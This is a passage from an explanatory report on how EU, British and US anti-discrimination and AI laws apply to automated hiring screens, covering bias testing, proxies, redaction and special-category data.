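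If the company had introduced or kept the policy for reasons connected with the ethnic origin of most residents, the policy was direct discrimination, even though it applied to everyone in the district. The Court mentioned as evidence the company's view that Roma people were mainly responsible for the tampering. Otherwise the policy was a neutral practice that caused a particular disadvantage, and the company had to justify it. Preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but the Bulgarian court had to ask whether other measures would work and, even if they would not, whether the harm was excessive. The Court of Justice thought the harm probably was excessive, because the policy stigmatised the whole district and kept residents from checking their bills.

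A hiring model that marks down applicants from one district would raise the same two questions. Deleting the postcode would probably remove the problem, as it would in Illinois, unless the resume named a school or local club that revealed the district.

The Court also treated Nikolova as protected, although it assumed she was not Roma, because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. Section 19A of Britain's Equality Act has applied a similar rule since January 2024. A man with a career gap for childcare could therefore challenge a penalty for such gaps that mainly hurts women, if it disadvantages him in substantially the same way.

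In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin. It found no discrimination where a Danish lender had asked a borrower born in Bosnia, but not his Danish-born partner, for extra identification. By that reasoning, one foreign place name left on a resume might not be enough to establish ethnic origin, while a languages line, a club and a school together would make a better case.

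Two older rulings help applicants who can't see how a screen reached its decision. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer paid women 6.85% less than men on average through supplements that nobody could trace to particular criteria. The Court held that when a pay system is completely opaque, the employer has to prove that it does not discriminate. The case concerned pay, but its reasoning would fit an unexplained score well. In *Meister* (2012), a software firm twice rejected a Russian-born engineer without an interview and gave no reason. The Court held that she had no right to see the successful candidate's file, but that a refusal to give any information can count towards an inference of discrimination.

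### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Providers will have to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, take measures against them, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Employers will have to assign trained people to that oversight, keep logs, and tell applicants that they are using the system.

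These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them by amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus, published as Regulation 2026/1744 (ICTRecht, *The Digital Omnibus for AI is here*, 2026). The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026. The rules for the class of high-risk systems that includes hiring systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The directives on discrimination already apply.

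The EU AI Act has an exception to its high-risk classification for systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, and a tool that just masks names would probably qualify. A tool that scores or ranks people by analysing their personal data would not, because the exception excludes profiling. Redacting the resumes first would not lower that tool's classification.

### Hiding group labels while testing for bias

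Data protection law makes it harder for European employers to keep the group labels that an audit needs. Ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation are special categories of personal data, which companies may process only on limited grounds. Sex and age are not special categories, so employers can test for gaps by sex or age under the ordinary rules.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools and found that some tools inferred applicants' gender and ethnicity from their applications, sometimes from the name alone. Its report, *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), found that this was often done without a lawful basis or the applicant's knowledge, and that the inferences were not accurate enough to monitor bias. Some tools also let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. The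 regulator made almost 300 recommendations.

The earlier arithmetic supports the regulator's point about accuracy, since random errors in guessing group membership made a failing screen appear to pass. New York City takes the same view and does not let auditors use inferred demographics in Local Law 144 audits.

British employers have the simpler option of asking applicants for their demographic data. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of opportunity, provided they don't use it to make decisions about the individual.

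The original AI Act let only providers of high-risk systems use special-category data to find and correct bias. The EU recently added Article 4a, which extends this permission to employers and to other AI systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a company can use such data only if the processing is "strictly necessary" and synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. The company must also limit reuse of the data, secure it, and delete it after correcting the bias.

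A vendor could use invented resumes to test whether a screen reacts to names, so it would struggle to show that it needed real applicants' ethnicity data for this test. An employer measuring pass rates has a good argument that it needs real data, because those rates depend on who applies. A redacted resume is not anonymised data if the employer can still match it to the applicant, and it may contain special-category data. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that information which indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation is special-category data, and a resume that lists volunteering at a mosque seems to reveal religion just as clearly.

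The deletion rule will be awkward for international employers that hire in California, where they must keep applicant records for four years. An EU employer should at least keep the totals, because it might have to defend the screen after deleting the individual data.

### Proxies, credit and justification compared

| Law | Does it mention proxies? | Does testing or redaction help? | How strict is the justification? |
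|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, any close correlation | Both can be evidence; neither is a complete defence | Overriding business purpose |
| Illinois | Zip codes only | Deleting zip codes avoids one rule | Job-related and necessary, from January 2027 |
| New Jersey | No specific ban on proxies | Employers must check vendors' tools | Necessary; an alternative need not be equally effective |
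| New York City | No | A yearly audit is compulsory; redaction earns nothing | None, only publication |
| Britain | No, but a perfect proxy is direct discrimination | Redaction can affect the remedy | Proportionate to a legitimate aim |
| EU directives | No, but see *CHEZ* | No set credit | Appropriate and necessary |
| EU AI Act | No | Providers must look for bias, from December 2027 | Not a test of liability |

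Connecticut will join California in treating anti-bias testing as evidence. From October 2027 its courts may consider such testing in discrimination cases, but an employer can't use its reliance on an automated tool as a defence, according to Epstein Becker Green. None of these laws exempts an employer from liability merely because it redacted the resumes.

Britain and the EU are the strictest on justification, because the employer must show that a less harmful measure would not have met its aim. Under Title VII and in New Jersey, the applicant must identify the less harmful alternative. The employer in the example has no evidence that career gaps predict performance, so it should lose in Britain and in any EU country. It should also lose in California and New Jersey if the applicant can get the pass rates. In Illinois it should lose under the law that takes effect in January.
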